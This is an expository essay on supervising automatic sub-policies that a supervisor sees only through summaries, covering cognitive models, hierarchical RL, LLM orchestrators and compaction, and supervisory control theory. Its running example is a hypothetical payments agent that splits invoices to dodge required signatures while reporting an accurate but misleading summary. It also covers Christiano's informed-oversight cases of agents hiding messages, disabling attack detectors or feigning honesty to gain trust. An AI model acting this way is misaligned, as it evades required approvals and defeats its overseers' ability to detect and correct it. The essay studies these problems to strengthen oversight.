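# Oversight of automatic sub-policies by a supervisor that sees only a summary

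## What does the supervisor see, and what is hidden from it?

In layered control, an agent such as an animal, a robot or a computer program has fast routines that act and a slower layer above them that sets goals. This upper layer, the *supervisor*, watches the routines' progress and can stop or redirect them. Each routine is a *sub-policy*, a learned or fixed procedure that turns a command into actions without step-by-step guidance. The *full record* is everything a sub-policy observed, wrote and did during a task. The supervisor normally gets a *summary*, a much shorter account of that record.

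The usual reason for splitting an agent this way is speed. A single reasoning engine that plans towards distant goals is too slow to dodge an obstacle, as the textbook section *Hierarchical Control* explains, so the lower layers do the reacting and pass a simpler picture upward. Its example is a delivery robot with three layers. The bottom layer steers. The middle layer heads for a pair of coordinates and turns left when it bumps into something. The top layer holds a list of places to visit. Each layer also has a function named *tell*, which produces its report to the layer above:

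tell(own memory, reports from below, commands from above) → report to the layer above

The top layer's only information about the robot's journey comes from the middle layer's *tell* function, which a designer wrote before the robot set off. Here, the function returns one bit indicating whether the robot arrived within 200 steps. The bit is the same for a straight run to the storeroom and a 190-step journey around obstacles. The textbook's program doesn't use the bit, since the top layer moves on to the next place either way.

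That may be fine for a delivery robot, but more is at stake in a hypothetical payments agent, where a supervisor oversees a sub-policy that pays suppliers. Any invoice above $5,000 needs a manager's signature, which takes days, and the company trained the sub-policy to pay quickly. The sub-policy has learned to split large bills to avoid the signature. When three bills of $18,000 arrive, it enters each one as four invoices of $4,500 and pays all twelve. The supervisor reads "12 invoices paid, all under the limit". This summary is accurate, but it omits that the invoices came from three larger bills, and that $54,000 was paid without the required signatures.

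Whether the supervisor could have noticed depends on what information the design passes up to it. Psychologists, machine-learning researchers and software companies have settled that question in different ways.

### The supervisory attentional system

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed a two-level model of human behaviour to explain why practised actions run without attention while new or dangerous ones demand it. The model's basic unit is the schema, a stored program for an action such as braking or changing gear. Active schemas compete for control. A schema gains activation when the surroundings match its trigger conditions or when a larger schema, such as driving, calls it, and it loses activation when a rival inhibits it. It takes control once its activation passes a threshold. This competition, which they called *contention scheduling*, handles routine behaviour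 without a supervisor.

The supervisor in their model, a limited-capacity attentional mechanism, can only raise or lower a schema's activation; it doesn't select or run schemas. A strong enough trigger can override its influence, as when people concentrating on one stream of words react to their own name in another. Once a schema has taken control, it keeps going until it finishes, is blocked or receives an active command to stop, even if its activation has since fallen.

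Norman and Shallice said little about what information reaches the supervisory mechanism. They proposed that it can monitor overall activity, and they assumed that it "has the possibility for access" to information about which schemas, or routines, contention scheduling has selected. It becomes involved when a task calls for planning or troubleshooting, when the action is new, dangerous or difficult, or when a habit has to be overridden. Outside those cases it may not be monitoring, and errors go undetected. In one of their examples, a man meant to fetch his car to drive to work but caught himself putting on his gardening boots and jacket. He made each movement correctly, but a familiar routine had replaced the intended one while the mechanism was not monitoring.

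Invoice splitting would get past the supervisor in much the same way. A $4,500 payment to a supplier is familiar and looks safe, so the supervisor would have no reason to examine it.

The evidence for the model in 1980 was suggestive. Norman and Shallice drew on everyday slips and introspection, and conceded that many existing attention experiments did not test their ideas directly. They also cited patients with frontal-lobe damage who keep sorting cards by an old rule after hearing that it is wrong, which is roughly how schemas should behave without a supervisor. A later survey built around the same account, *Order and disorder in everyday action*, still treats the existence of multiple control systems as an issue.

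### Feudal reinforcement learning

Norman and Shallice were vague about what information passes up to the supervisor. Dayan and Hinton specified it in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* because they were building a machine that had to learn through it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward, and their agent had to find a goal in a maze. The top manager covers the whole maze, managers below it cover a quarter each, and the division continues down to single squares. An intermediate manager can order a move north, south, east or west into the neighbouring region, or a search of the current region. It then hands over control and regains it only when the agent's position changes on the manager's own coarse map.

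The hierarchy follows two principles. Under *reward hiding*, a sub-manager earns reward for carrying out its manager's order even if the order was a mistake, and earns nothing for reaching the larger goal by disobeying. Under *information hiding*, a sub-manager does not know what task its manager received, and a manager does not know which choices the level below made to carry out its order.

A manager still needs some way to tell whether its command has been met and some measure of how much effort that took. In the maze, it needs to know whether the agent reached the region and how long the path was.

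Suppose the payments supervisor sees only this information, with "all invoices paid, none above the limit" as its satisfaction condition and the time taken as its cost measure. Splitting meets the condition and takes less time, so under reward hiding the sub-policy should get its reward. The fault is in the condition the company wrote, and the supervisor sees nothing that would reveal it.

Dayan and Hinton's learning rule had a safeguard. A manager learns from a move only if every level below it followed its orders, because Dayan and Hinton wanted managers to learn only from "the honest labour of sub-managers". Checking this takes information from every lower level, which is more than a manager has under information hiding. The training program did the checking, and a company would have to supply an equivalent itself.

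In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was slower at first than standard Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each position, but it later became much faster at finding the goal. Dayan and Hinton advised treating this comparison with care because they had made little effort to tune either system. They also found that the way they had divided the maze made the trained agent take a worse route in some places, which a manager would see, if at all, as a slightly longer path.

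Dayan and Hinton's more serious concern was that the agent's future depends on finer detail than the high-level states contain, which "can render the problem insoluble". The task is then no longer Markovian, meaning that the manager's description of the present leaves out something that affects what happens next. For example, two squares on opposite sides of a wall may lie in the same quarter, so the manager's map shows them as one state. An order to go south succeeds quickly from one square and fails from the other, and no amount of experience teaches the manager which square the agent is in. The manager needs a finer map, and they pointed to an existing method that detects such cases and refines the states.

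The payments supervisor has the same difficulty, because an honest week with twelve small bills also produces the summary "12 invoices paid, all under the limit". A supervisor that reads only this line can't tell the honest week from the dishonest one, however capable it is.

### The Common Model of Cognition

Both of these designs put the supervisor in a separate layer. The Common Model of Cognition, a consensus description of what several computer models of the mind share, has no such layer. It centres on *working memory*, which holds the current situation, the agent's goals and intermediate results. *Procedural memory* holds skills, typically as rules with conditions and actions. At each step, procedural memory tests the contents of working memory, selects one action and changes working memory accordingly. In models of human behaviour, a step takes about 50 milliseconds.

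Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, describe how an agent could reason about its own thinking. One option, for which they cite MIDCA and Clarion as examples, was to add modules that monitor cognition and have access to representations of the agent's procedural knowledge. They chose instead to have the ordinary cognitive cycle do the supervising whenever working memory contains information about the agent itself. This reasoning can use only what is in working memory. No other module can examine the long-term memories, including the procedural memory that drives behaviour. They acknowledge that this "sacrifices omniscient metareasoning", but accept the loss in return for efficient processing and a better fit with models of memory in the brain. The restriction is a design choice, so a designer who cared more about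 inspection could choose differently.

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) examines two prominent architectures of this family. Each module posts a status to working memory, such as "busy", "success" or "failure", and this is the agent's only source of data about the processing underneath. The architecture also keeps statistics, such as how useful a rule has been, but these are behind what Laird calls a "wall". An agent can learn these only indirectly, for example by noticing how quickly a memory is retrieved.

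The supervisor sees even less of skills. ACT-R posts no status for procedural memory. Soar posts one when procedural memory fails to select an action, which allows the system to reason about what went wrong. If a skill always selects an action without difficulty, Soar posts no such status. The 2025 proposal gives the supervisor more information through process-state buffers, short status notes from every module, and through an episodic memory that can retrieve past contents of working memory for review.

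Laird and colleagues illustrate the review with an imagined one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. When its instructor tells it to do better, the robot recalls a trace of its behaviour, notices that it keeps closing the door only to open it again, and learns to leave it open while items remain. It finds the fault from the record of its actions, without reading the rule that made it close the door. But it reviews that record only because the instructor complained, and a payments agent that clears its queue early is unlikely to draw complaints.

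### Orchestrators, subagents and compaction

Language-model systems now use a similar arrangement, communicating through ordinary text. The supervisor, called the *orchestrator*, is a language model that delegates tasks to other model instances, called *subagents*. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026), which describes software for running such systems, defines the orchestrator as an ordinary agent with a favourable position in the flow of information.

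Some information is hidden from the supervisor because the *context window*, the text a model can use at one moment, is limited. Developers measure it in tokens (words or pieces of words), and file contents and program output fill it quickly. Two techniques, handoff and compaction, keep it manageable.

A *handoff* passes work from one agent to another through a written account. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation, and the parent itself passes on only the text of the assignment. The parent then receives the subagent's final message but not the intermediate steps, and may shorten that message further in its own answer to the user. By default, subagents can nest three layers deep, so an action at the lowest layer may pass through four successive write-ups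 before a person reads about it.

The summary can be much shorter than the material the subagent read. In an illustrative session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 to its parent, along with a note of token counts and duration. That note is similar to the cost measure that Dayan and Hinton thought a manager needed.

Some research systems deliberately limit the information that passes between agents. In *Hermes* (2026), subagents at the lowest level never see the original problem, and the agent that delegates to them has access only to their reports. When a delegating agent finishes, its instructions limit it to at most two concise lines and a final answer. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) gives its orchestrators more information: the original task, the current objective, descriptions of the larger tasks it belongs to, summaries of prerequisite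 results, the workers' reports and a list of work in progress. The finished result also includes references to evidence that a reader higher up can consult.

*Compaction* replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary when the context window fills up. Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends it as the primary strategy for long-running work. In Anthropic's example session, the agent keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, the files involved with important code snippets, the errors and their fixes, and the pending and current work. It loses full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. A supervisor can therefore lose access to information it once read in full.

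A person may not be able to check what survived compaction, either. OpenAI offers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item, which it describes as opaque and not meant for human interpretation. According to OpenAI documentation that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, this compaction keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's earlier messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item.

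How much is in one supervisor's view at a given moment? Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, list it for a security-testing agent in which a supervisor chooses tasks and an executor carries them out:

- the open tasks
- four recently closed tasks
- whatever context the current dependencies require
- six recent observations, plus any that a task rests on
- an aggregate of the history
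- four recent history items
- four recent diagnostics

A database keeps the entire history, so an early observation remains stored after it has dropped out of the supervisor's view. Lovelace and colleagues therefore call this a limit on retrieval, not storage. Anthropic likewise stores its subagents' transcripts in separate files, but the supervisor doesn't look at them.

The most elaborate version is a Salesforce system that Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*. It has seven levels, from a single tool call lasting seconds to a goal lasting a week, and each level keeps a file of bounded size that summarises the level below. The session that makes the decisions reads at most forty lines of any log or source and delegates the rest. A few kinds of message, including escalations and verdicts to stop an experiment, pass between levels uncompressed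 because compression would hide them. Over ten days the system reproduced a published machine-learning result through 47 context resets, with a person attending once a day. Nijkamp and colleagues present this as an existence proof from one campaign. It shows that a supervisor with a very narrow view can get long, difficult work done, but it doesn't show whether that supervisor would catch a sub-policy that misbehaves.

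### Selection, compression and time

The phrase "the supervisor sees only a summary" covers three limits that need different remedies. *Selection* limits which events are reported, *compression* limits how much detail the report gives about them, and *time* limits how far back the supervisor can see.

In real systems, compression, time and selection hide different amounts. Lovelace and colleagues' agent stores each observation as an exact excerpt of real program output, so the six recent ones lose little to compression, and most of what is hidden is hidden because it is older. The aggregate history reaches further back but in less detail. The delivery robot's top layer misses information mainly through selection, because collisions and detours are never reported.

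In the payments case, lifting the time limit and lifting compression have quite different effects. If the company lifts only the time limit, the supervisor can read a year of one-line summaries, but it learns from each only that the invoices were under the limit. If the company lifts only compression, the supervisor gets twelve lines with supplier, date and amount, and a careful reader would ask why three suppliers each received four equal payments. But if the sub-policy pays one part of each bill per week, each week's complete list shows only one payment to each supplier, so the supervisor wouldn't see the repeated payments.

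The easiest fix is to include the fact that the summary left out. "3 bills received, 12 invoices paid, all under the limit" is only three words longer than the original, and it reveals that the bills were split to stay under the limit. But somebody had to know in advance that the number of bills mattered.

### Actions and the procedure behind them

Suppose the company removes all three limits and the supervisor reads the full record, with every bill, every payment and every line the sub-policy wrote. The supervisor now sees every action but still not the procedure that produced them, and several procedures fit the record. The sub-policy might split any bill above the limit, split bills only when signatures are slow, or split them only for these three suppliers because it learned from old correspondence that they accept instalments. All three procedures produce the same twelve payments this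 week, but they would produce different payments once signatures speed up or a new supplier sends a large bill.

Conversely, access to the procedure alone would not show what the sub-policy had done. An engineer who finds a rule such as "if the amount exceeds the limit, divide it" knows what the sub-policy would do with an amount over the limit, but still needs the record to find out whether any money moved.

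The four designs mostly give the supervisor some view of actions but none of the procedure behind them. Norman and Shallice's mechanism may be able to detect which schema is running. Dayan and Hinton's manager is told that the agent has arrived and at what cost. Laird and colleagues' agent can replay its own past but cannot inspect its rules. An orchestrator could in principle open a subagent's transcript, which may include written reasoning, but the subagent produced that text too, and it may not match the underlying computation.

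How much this matters depends on the supervisor's job. The full record may well be enough to decide whether last week's payments were proper. But to decide whether the sub-policy can run unattended next quarter, with a new limit and new suppliers, the supervisor needs either some knowledge of the procedure or a record varied enough to rule out the worse explanations of the past payments.

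## What must a summary contain for oversight to be possible?

A supervisor can read every summary it receives and still prevent nothing. In the payments case, it might notice the split bills a month late, notice them the same day but have no authority to hold a payment, or have the authority but hold the wrong payment. *Meaningful oversight* changes the outcome, which requires the supervisor to detect the faults that matter, learn of them in time, have the power to act and respond correctly. Because a failure at any of these steps leaves the fault in place, a supervisor that detects 90% of faults, learns of 90% of those in time, can act on 90% of those and then responds correctly 90% of the time corrects only about 66% of faults.

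*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) separates control, which operates before or during a task and aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which sets policy or reviews events afterwards. It adds that oversight meant to prevent failures also needs control. A supervisor that can stop its sub-policies has both jobs. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, paraphrases Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring people who can genuinely interpret, intervene and override.

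To detect a fault, the supervisor needs the summary of a faulty run to differ from the summary of a sound one. To act in time, it must receive the summary before the money leaves. Its power to act comes mostly from permissions and a working stop button, but the summary must also identify what to stop. A warning that "one of this week's 4,000 payments broke a rule" is of little use, even if true. To respond correctly, the supervisor also needs different summaries for faults with different remedies, since a split bill needs a signature and a bill paid twice needs a refund.

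### Why a summary cannot add evidence

Let F stand for whether a run was faulty, T for the full record and S for the summary. Information theorists use *mutual information*, written I(F;T), for the average amount by which learning T reduces uncertainty about F, in bits. If the fault affects the record, and the summariser makes the summary from the record alone, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

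I(F;S) ≤ I(F;T)

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what the summary and the record together reveal about the fault, depending on which one a person reads first:

I(F;T) + I(F;S|T) = I(F;S) + I(F;T|S)

Someone who already has the record learns nothing more about the fault from the summary, so I(F;S|T) is zero and I(F;S) = I(F;T) − I(F;T|S). The loss, I(F;T|S), is how much more a reader of the summary would learn about the fault by reading the record. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the summary keeps all the record's information about the fault.

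The inequality applies only when the summariser works from the record alone. A summariser that also checks the company's bank statements can report things the record does not contain. The inequality also concerns the information in a text, which may be more than a busy reader takes in. A person with ten minutes may well learn more from one good page than from 400 pages of logs.

Bits don't measure usefulness, though. The statistician David Blackwell dealt with usefulness in the early 1950s. A signal S is a *garbling* of T if someone could produce S from T, perhaps with the help of dice, without looking at F:

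P(S=s | F=f) = Σₜ P(S=s | T=t) × P(T=t | F=f)

Blackwell proved that no decision-maker does better with a garbled signal than with the original, whatever their options, payoffs and prior beliefs. This is because anyone who has the record can run the summariser and do whatever the summary's reader would have done. The converse is also true but harder to prove. If one signal is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, the second must be a garbling of the first.

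If neither of two summaries is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decisions. A list of amounts helps a supervisor looking for payments just under the limit, while a list of suppliers helps one looking for payments to unfamiliar ones. A designer therefore can't pick the best summary until they know what the supervisor has to decide.

### A summary with information but no value

Suppose 2% of a sub-policy's runs contain a fault. The full record shows a warning sign in 95% of faulty runs and 1% of sound ones. A summariser passes a sign on 40% of the time, whether or not the run is faulty, and never reports one that isn't in the record. An inspection carries a loss of 1 and always finds the fault in time, while a missed fault carries a loss of 90. Inspecting therefore reduces the expected loss when the chance of a fault is above 1/90, or about 1.11%.

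Of 10,000 runs, 200 are faulty, and the record shows a sign of a fault in 190 of them and in 98 sound runs. That leaves 9,712 clean records, of which 10 belong to faulty runs. A clean record therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 2% to about 0.10%, and the supervisor can safely let the run proceed.

The summariser passes on only 76 of the 190 signs from faulty runs. The other 114 faulty runs now look clean, along with the 10 that never showed a sign. The chance of a fault behind a clean summary is

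(0.02 × 0.62) / (0.02 × 0.62 + 0.98 × 0.996) ≈ 1.25%

where 0.62 and 0.996 are the chances that a faulty run and a sound run produce a clean summary. Since 1.25% is above 1.11%, the supervisor should inspect even when the summary is clean. It should obviously inspect when the summary contains a warning, and with no summary at all it would inspect too, because 2% is also above 1.11%. The summary never changes what the supervisor does, so it is worth nothing.

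| Rule, over 10,000 runs | Inspections | Missed faults | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspect every run | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Inspect when the summary shows a sign | 115 | 124 | 11,275 |
| Inspect when the record shows a sign | 288 | 10 | 1,188 |

Trusting the clean summaries is worse than ignoring them. A supervisor that wrongly assumed the summariser passed on every sign of a fault would trust them and put the chance of a fault at 0.10%, when it is twelve times higher.

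A warning means a 66% chance of a fault whether it appears in the record or the summary. But the summariser leaves out some warnings, which makes clean reports less reliable, and these are most of what the supervisor reads. Checking the record for a warning removes 0.103 of the 0.141 bits of uncertainty about the fault, while checking the summary removes 0.035. The summary therefore keeps about a third of the record's information about the fault but none of its value to the supervisor.

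The result depends on the figures. If the summariser passed on more than about 48% of the signs, a clean summary would bring the risk below 1.11% and the supervisor could skip the inspection. The summariser that passes on 40% of them would be worth having if a missed fault cost 70, because inspection would then be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1.43%.

### One reliable bit

This supervisor would still have to inspect all 10,000 runs if it had a twenty-page summary of each that covered everything except the warning sign and things connected with it. A one-bit summary, "warning sign" or "no warning sign", would give it the full saving if the bit were always right, because in this example the rest of the record has no bearing on whether the run is faulty. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. It keeps all the information in the record about whether the run is faulty,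 so the data-processing inequality becomes an equality.

A summary's relevance matters more than its length. One bit is more than enough to resolve the uncertainty about the fault, which is only 0.141 bits. In the payments case, that bit could indicate whether the number of payments equals the number of bills.

But the bit must measure what the supervisor needs to check. Comparing bills with payments would not reveal a payment into a forged bank account. The delivery robot's bit, which records whether it arrived within 200 steps, may be perfectly reliable but is useless for counting collisions. Whatever computes the bit also needs access to the full record, and a sub-policy that computes its own bit may have an incentive to misreport it.

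### Histories that look alike

Control engineers have an exact test of whether a supervisor sees enough. They model a machine as a *discrete-event system*, which moves from state to state through events such as a valve opening or a payment leaving. The supervisor can block some events, called controllable, such as the release of a payment, but not others, such as the arrival of a bill. It cannot see some events at all.

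Lin and Wonham set out the test, *observability*, in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). Let L contain every history the system can produce, let K contain the histories that the rules permit, finished or not, and let P(s) be what the supervisor sees of history s. K is observable if, for every two histories s and s′ in K and every controllable event e:

if P(s) = P(s′), and se is in K, and s′e is in L, then s′e is in K

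Here se means history s followed by event e. If the rules permit an event after one history, they must also permit it after any other history that looks the same to the supervisor and after which the event can occur. This is because a supervisor that can't distinguish two histories issues the same control action after both (Lima's 2002 lecture notes, *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems Supervisory Control*).

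The companion condition, *controllability*, requires that no event the supervisor cannot block can lead from a permitted history to a forbidden one. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) recount in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a supervisor that enforces K without leaving the system stuck. If the rules fail either condition, no supervisor with that view can enforce them exactly.

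Suppose the company lets the sub-policy enter a large bill as several invoices but forbids it to release the money until a manager has signed. The supervisor reads the same summary, "12 invoices entered, all under the limit", in an honest week and in a week of split bills. The rules permit the release in the honest week and forbid it in the other, so they fail the test. The supervisor can either hold all payments, which makes honest suppliers wait, or release them all. To avoid both, the company has to change the summary.

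Observability requires the supervisor to tell two histories apart only if they call for different treatment, so it need not know exactly what happened. A stricter condition, *normality*, requires that permitted and forbidden histories never look alike. Its drawback, Cai and colleagues note, is that the supervisor may then block only events it can observe.

When a set of rules fails the observability test, engineers usually look for a tighter set that passes. There may be no single most permissive choice, because two sets of permitted histories can each pass while their combination fails. Cai and colleagues solved this with *relative observability*, which compares histories that look the same to the supervisor within a fixed, wider set. This test always has a single most permissive solution, which is generally less restrictive than the one normality gives.

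The condition ignores probabilities, so a single lookalike pair breaks it, however rare. Even the full record in the inspection example fails the condition, because 10 faulty runs in 10,000 look clean, yet a supervisor that uses this record does well. The condition suits rules that must never be broken, but the cost calculation is a better guide for ordinary faults.

### Detection before a deadline

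Observability concerns the next action. A supervisor may also need to infer a hidden fault soon after it happens, and the corresponding property is *diagnosability*. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces its origins to work connected with Ford and the building-controls company Johnson Controls in the early 1990s. One early model was a heating system in which a valve could stick or a pump could fail. It had only a flow sensor and a pump-pressure sensor, so the faults had to be inferred.

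A fault is diagnosable if, within some fixed number of events after it occurs, every history consistent with the supervisor's observations contains it, so the supervisor can be certain it occurred. It is not diagnosable if a history with the fault and a history without it can look the same indefinitely. Engineers can test for this efficiently by running two copies of the system's model side by side and searching for such a pair of histories.

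Diagnosability allows any finite n, but meaningful oversight has a deadline. If a payment becomes irrevocable ten events after a bill is split, a summary that reveals the split after fifty events comes too late to stop the payment, and the company can only ask for its money back. Speed makes the deadline tighter for AI agents. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents move fast and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade through workflows. A weekly summary might contain every relevant fact and still arrive too late for the supervisor to intervene.

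Security researchers want the reverse of diagnosability, which they call *opacity*. A system is opaque if every history that contains a secret looks like one that does not. Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong form of the lack of diagnosability. Privacy can therefore conflict with oversight, because a company that removes supplier names from its summaries to protect privacy may also remove the evidence of a split bill.

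### Supervising from a coarser model

A summary usually comes with a coarser model of the work. The payments supervisor tracks bills and invoices, while the sub-policy handles form fields and database entries. The supervisor can rely on its coarser model if it is consistent with the sub-policy's more detailed one.

*Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) works out such a fit for agents described as logical programs. In its example, an agent takes an express shipment from a warehouse to a café, and the rules forbid any delay. Bad weather or roadworks can delay the shipment at one junction, and the supervisor can't prevent either, so it has to forbid the road leading there. The high-level model replaces roads with routes and the two kinds of delay with a single delay event. It can leave out the cause of a delay because the rules forbid both kinds.

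They showed that a designer can work out the least restrictive supervisor on the high-level model alone and then fill in the details locally. This requires that every complete low-level run correspond to some sequence of high-level actions, and that the supervisor's control over a high-level action match its control over the steps that carry it out. The payments supervisor fails the first requirement because nothing in its vocabulary corresponds to splitting a bill. It would fail the second if its model allowed it to halt a payment midway when the bank treats the transfer as a single irrevocable step.

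The problem is harder when the supervisor also misses some events. Komenda and Masopust (2019), in *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, studied *observation consistency*. Under this condition, whenever two high-level histories look alike to the supervisor, some pair of detailed histories behind them must also look alike. Together with a few technical conditions, this ensures that a supervisor can enforce a rule in the coarse model exactly when one can enforce it in the real system. They found that the condition does not guarantee the least restrictive supervisor, and proposed a stronger version in which every detailed history behind one high-level history must look like some detailed history behind the other.

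In *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2026), Miao, Komenda, Masopust and colleagues proved that no algorithm can check either version of observation consistency for every finite-state system. This holds even for systems with only five kinds of event, of which the supervisor observes two and the coarse model keeps three. The 2019 paper had wrongly reported that an algorithm can check observation consistency.

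A designer can still check many particular systems. A program can always test a suspected counterexample, and Miao and colleagues identified a class of systems for which an algorithm can determine whether the coarse model can be trusted, though it may be slow. In this class, every loop in the system's behaviour includes an event that the coarse model keeps and the supervisor observes. A sub-policy with regular visible checkpoints would qualify if it could never cycle indefinitely between them. The checkpoints make the check possible but don't guarantee that the coarse model will pass it.

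### Requisite variety

Writers on oversight often appeal to the *law of requisite variety*, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. As Telukunta and colleagues describe it, a regulator that has to keep some quantity within limits needs responses as varied as the disturbances it faces, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. In the simplest version, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, so a regulator with R responses to D disturbances can't reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. For example, a supervisor with three remedies for twelve such faults is left with at least four outcomes, so it can't bring every fault to a single good one.

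The law applies to summaries because a supervisor that acts only on its summary, by a fixed rule, can have no more responses than the summary has possible values. The delivery robot's one-bit report therefore allows at most two responses. If five kinds of fault each need a different remedy, and a sound run needs to be left alone, the summary must have at least six possible values.

A summary can be less varied than the record, and a supervisor simpler than the sub-policy, because disturbances that need the same response count as one. If stopping is always safe and sufficient, the supervisor needs only two responses, stop and continue, and one reliable bit to choose between them, however many kinds of fault there are. Having many responses doesn't guarantee success, because the supervisor must also be able to tell which one a fault needs.

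Telukunta and colleagues express the law as an inequality in which human variety, multiplied by the gain from supporting tools, must at least equal the agent's peak behavioural variety. They argue that unaided human oversight fails this test. Their conclusion follows if every difference in behaviour needs a different response, but most payments differ in ways that don't need one. The inequality is more useful if a company counts only the faults and remedies that matter to it.

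They also cite a later result by Conant and Ashby that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. The model can be simple. In the inspection example, it consists of the fault rate, how often the signs appear, how often the summariser drops them and how serious mistakes are.

### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a harder case, the *informed oversight problem*, in which an overseer sees an agent's entire output and still can't judge it. The problem arises in reinforcement learning when the overseer sets the agent's reward. Christiano's example was an agent that is supposed to produce original art. The overseer can examine a whole painting without discovering whether the agent copied it, because that depends on which other works the agent drew on. If the agent looked them up in an external memory, the overseer can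 check what it looked at. If training has stored them in the agent's parameters, the overseer would need new techniques to find them.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, restated the problem more formally. An agent A produces an action y, whose true value is U(y), and an overseer B gives it the reward B(y). The reward works as intended if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make. Even an overseer smarter than the agent may fall short of this, because the agent may have thoughts while choosing y that the overseer never has. For example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its own solutions don't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution. In another example the overseer wants cat pictures with no hidden messages. It can't detect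 the messages, so it has to give every picture the same score.

A comment on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* points out a difference between these examples. The Sudoku agent can justify its answer by revealing the rest of the solution, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message, only that it does contain one. In the picture's case, the overseer needs someone to produce the arguments against an action, and the agent has little reason to volunteer them. Similarly, the payments sub-policy can show that a manager signed by attaching the signature, but it can't so easily show that it has withheld no bills.

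Christiano claimed that the overseer must know what the agent knows. Suppose a computer's owner rewards an agent whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack. Training then favours any action that keeps the owner from seeing signs of an attack, including disabling the attack detectors. Watching all the network traffic may not help, since a sequence of bits can look innocent to anyone who lacks the agent's knowledge of what those bits will do.

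One objection was that the overseer could give a low score to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer that rejects them all gives up much of the agent's usefulness. If the overseer accepts them because similar actions have worked before, the agent may still have information showing that this one only looks good.

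A participant in the same discussion took Christiano's answers to mean that the overseer need only understand the model well enough to make sure it isn't doing something malign, which might be a lot easier than understanding it fully, and asked whether that was right. Christiano agreed that full understanding isn't required, but said the overseer needs to understand what facts the model knows, whether or not they relate to malign behaviour. Christiano suggested that linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, probably knows nothing its user doesn't, even though running it is much easier than designing the same model by hand.

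This reply makes the payments supervisor's task more manageable. The supervisor doesn't need to trace the sub-policy's computations, but if the sub-policy has learned that splitting a bill avoids the signature, the supervisor needs to know that too. However, "what the model knows" has no settled definition for a large neural network, and Christiano acknowledged that the attempts to define it were still fuzzy. The argument also applies most strongly to an agent whose training rewards it for the overseer's approval. It applies less to a fixed script, which can be faulty but has no training process searching for faults that its supervisor will miss.

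A good track record doesn't remove the problem. If every report the supervisor has checked was true, that fits a sub-policy that always reports truthfully and one that does so only when the supervisor can check equally well. Christiano allowed that an overseer may reasonably trust the process if simple truthfulness was the more likely hypothesis to begin with. The hard case is a process that reports truthfully to earn trust and exploit it later, because its outputs look the same as an honest process's until it does. Random audits reduce the problem by making more of the reports checkable, but only for faults the auditor would recognise.

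## How do people supervise skills they cannot observe from within?

A skilled typist also supervises a procedure without seeing how it works. This problem is milder than Christiano's, because typing involves no incentive to hide faults. It is also much easier to study, because a computer can log every keystroke and psychologists can compare the log with the typist's own account.

Typists know little about their own skill. Vanderbilt University (2013) reported a study in which Kristy Snyder, Gordon Logan and colleagues asked skilled typists to fill in a blank keyboard. The typists typed about 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy, but on average they placed only 15 letters correctly. Novices don't appear to learn the key positions either, so typists may never have had this knowledge in a form they could report, rather than having forgotten it as the skill became automatic.

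### The two-loop theory

Logan and another psychologist, Matthew Crump, explain this with two feedback loops, one inside the other. The outer loop, which is the supervisor, reads or composes the text, passes one word at a time to the inner loop, and checks the result on the screen. The inner loop, which is the sub-policy, turns each word into letters and finger movements and checks them by the feel of the fingers on the keys. The outer loop gives no commands about single letters, so it needs no information about where the keys are.

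The separation comes with practice. According to *Typing expertise in a large student population*, novices rely on working memory from planning a word through striking the keys, while experts strike the keys automatically. Experts also type real words faster than nonsense strings, which *Non-dominant hand contractions do not facilitate performance under pressure* lists among the evidence for the theory. Unlike a nonsense string, a familiar word can trigger a learned sequence of keystrokes.

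### Altered screens

If the outer loop relies on the screen to detect errors and the inner loop relies on the fingers, changing the screen should mislead only the outer loop. Logan and Crump tested this in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (*Science*, 2010). Their program inserted errors into correctly typed words on 6% of trials and silently corrected about 45% of the typists' real errors. They questioned the typists to assess the outer loop and measured typing speed to assess the inner loop, because people slow down briefly after hitting a wrong key.

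In the first experiment, three groups of 24 typists evaluated their overall performance. In the second, 24 typists each typed 600 words and judged each word right after typing it. In both, the typists blamed themselves for errors the program had inserted and took credit for errors it had corrected. Their fingers slowed after their own errors, including those the program had corrected, but not after the inserted ones.

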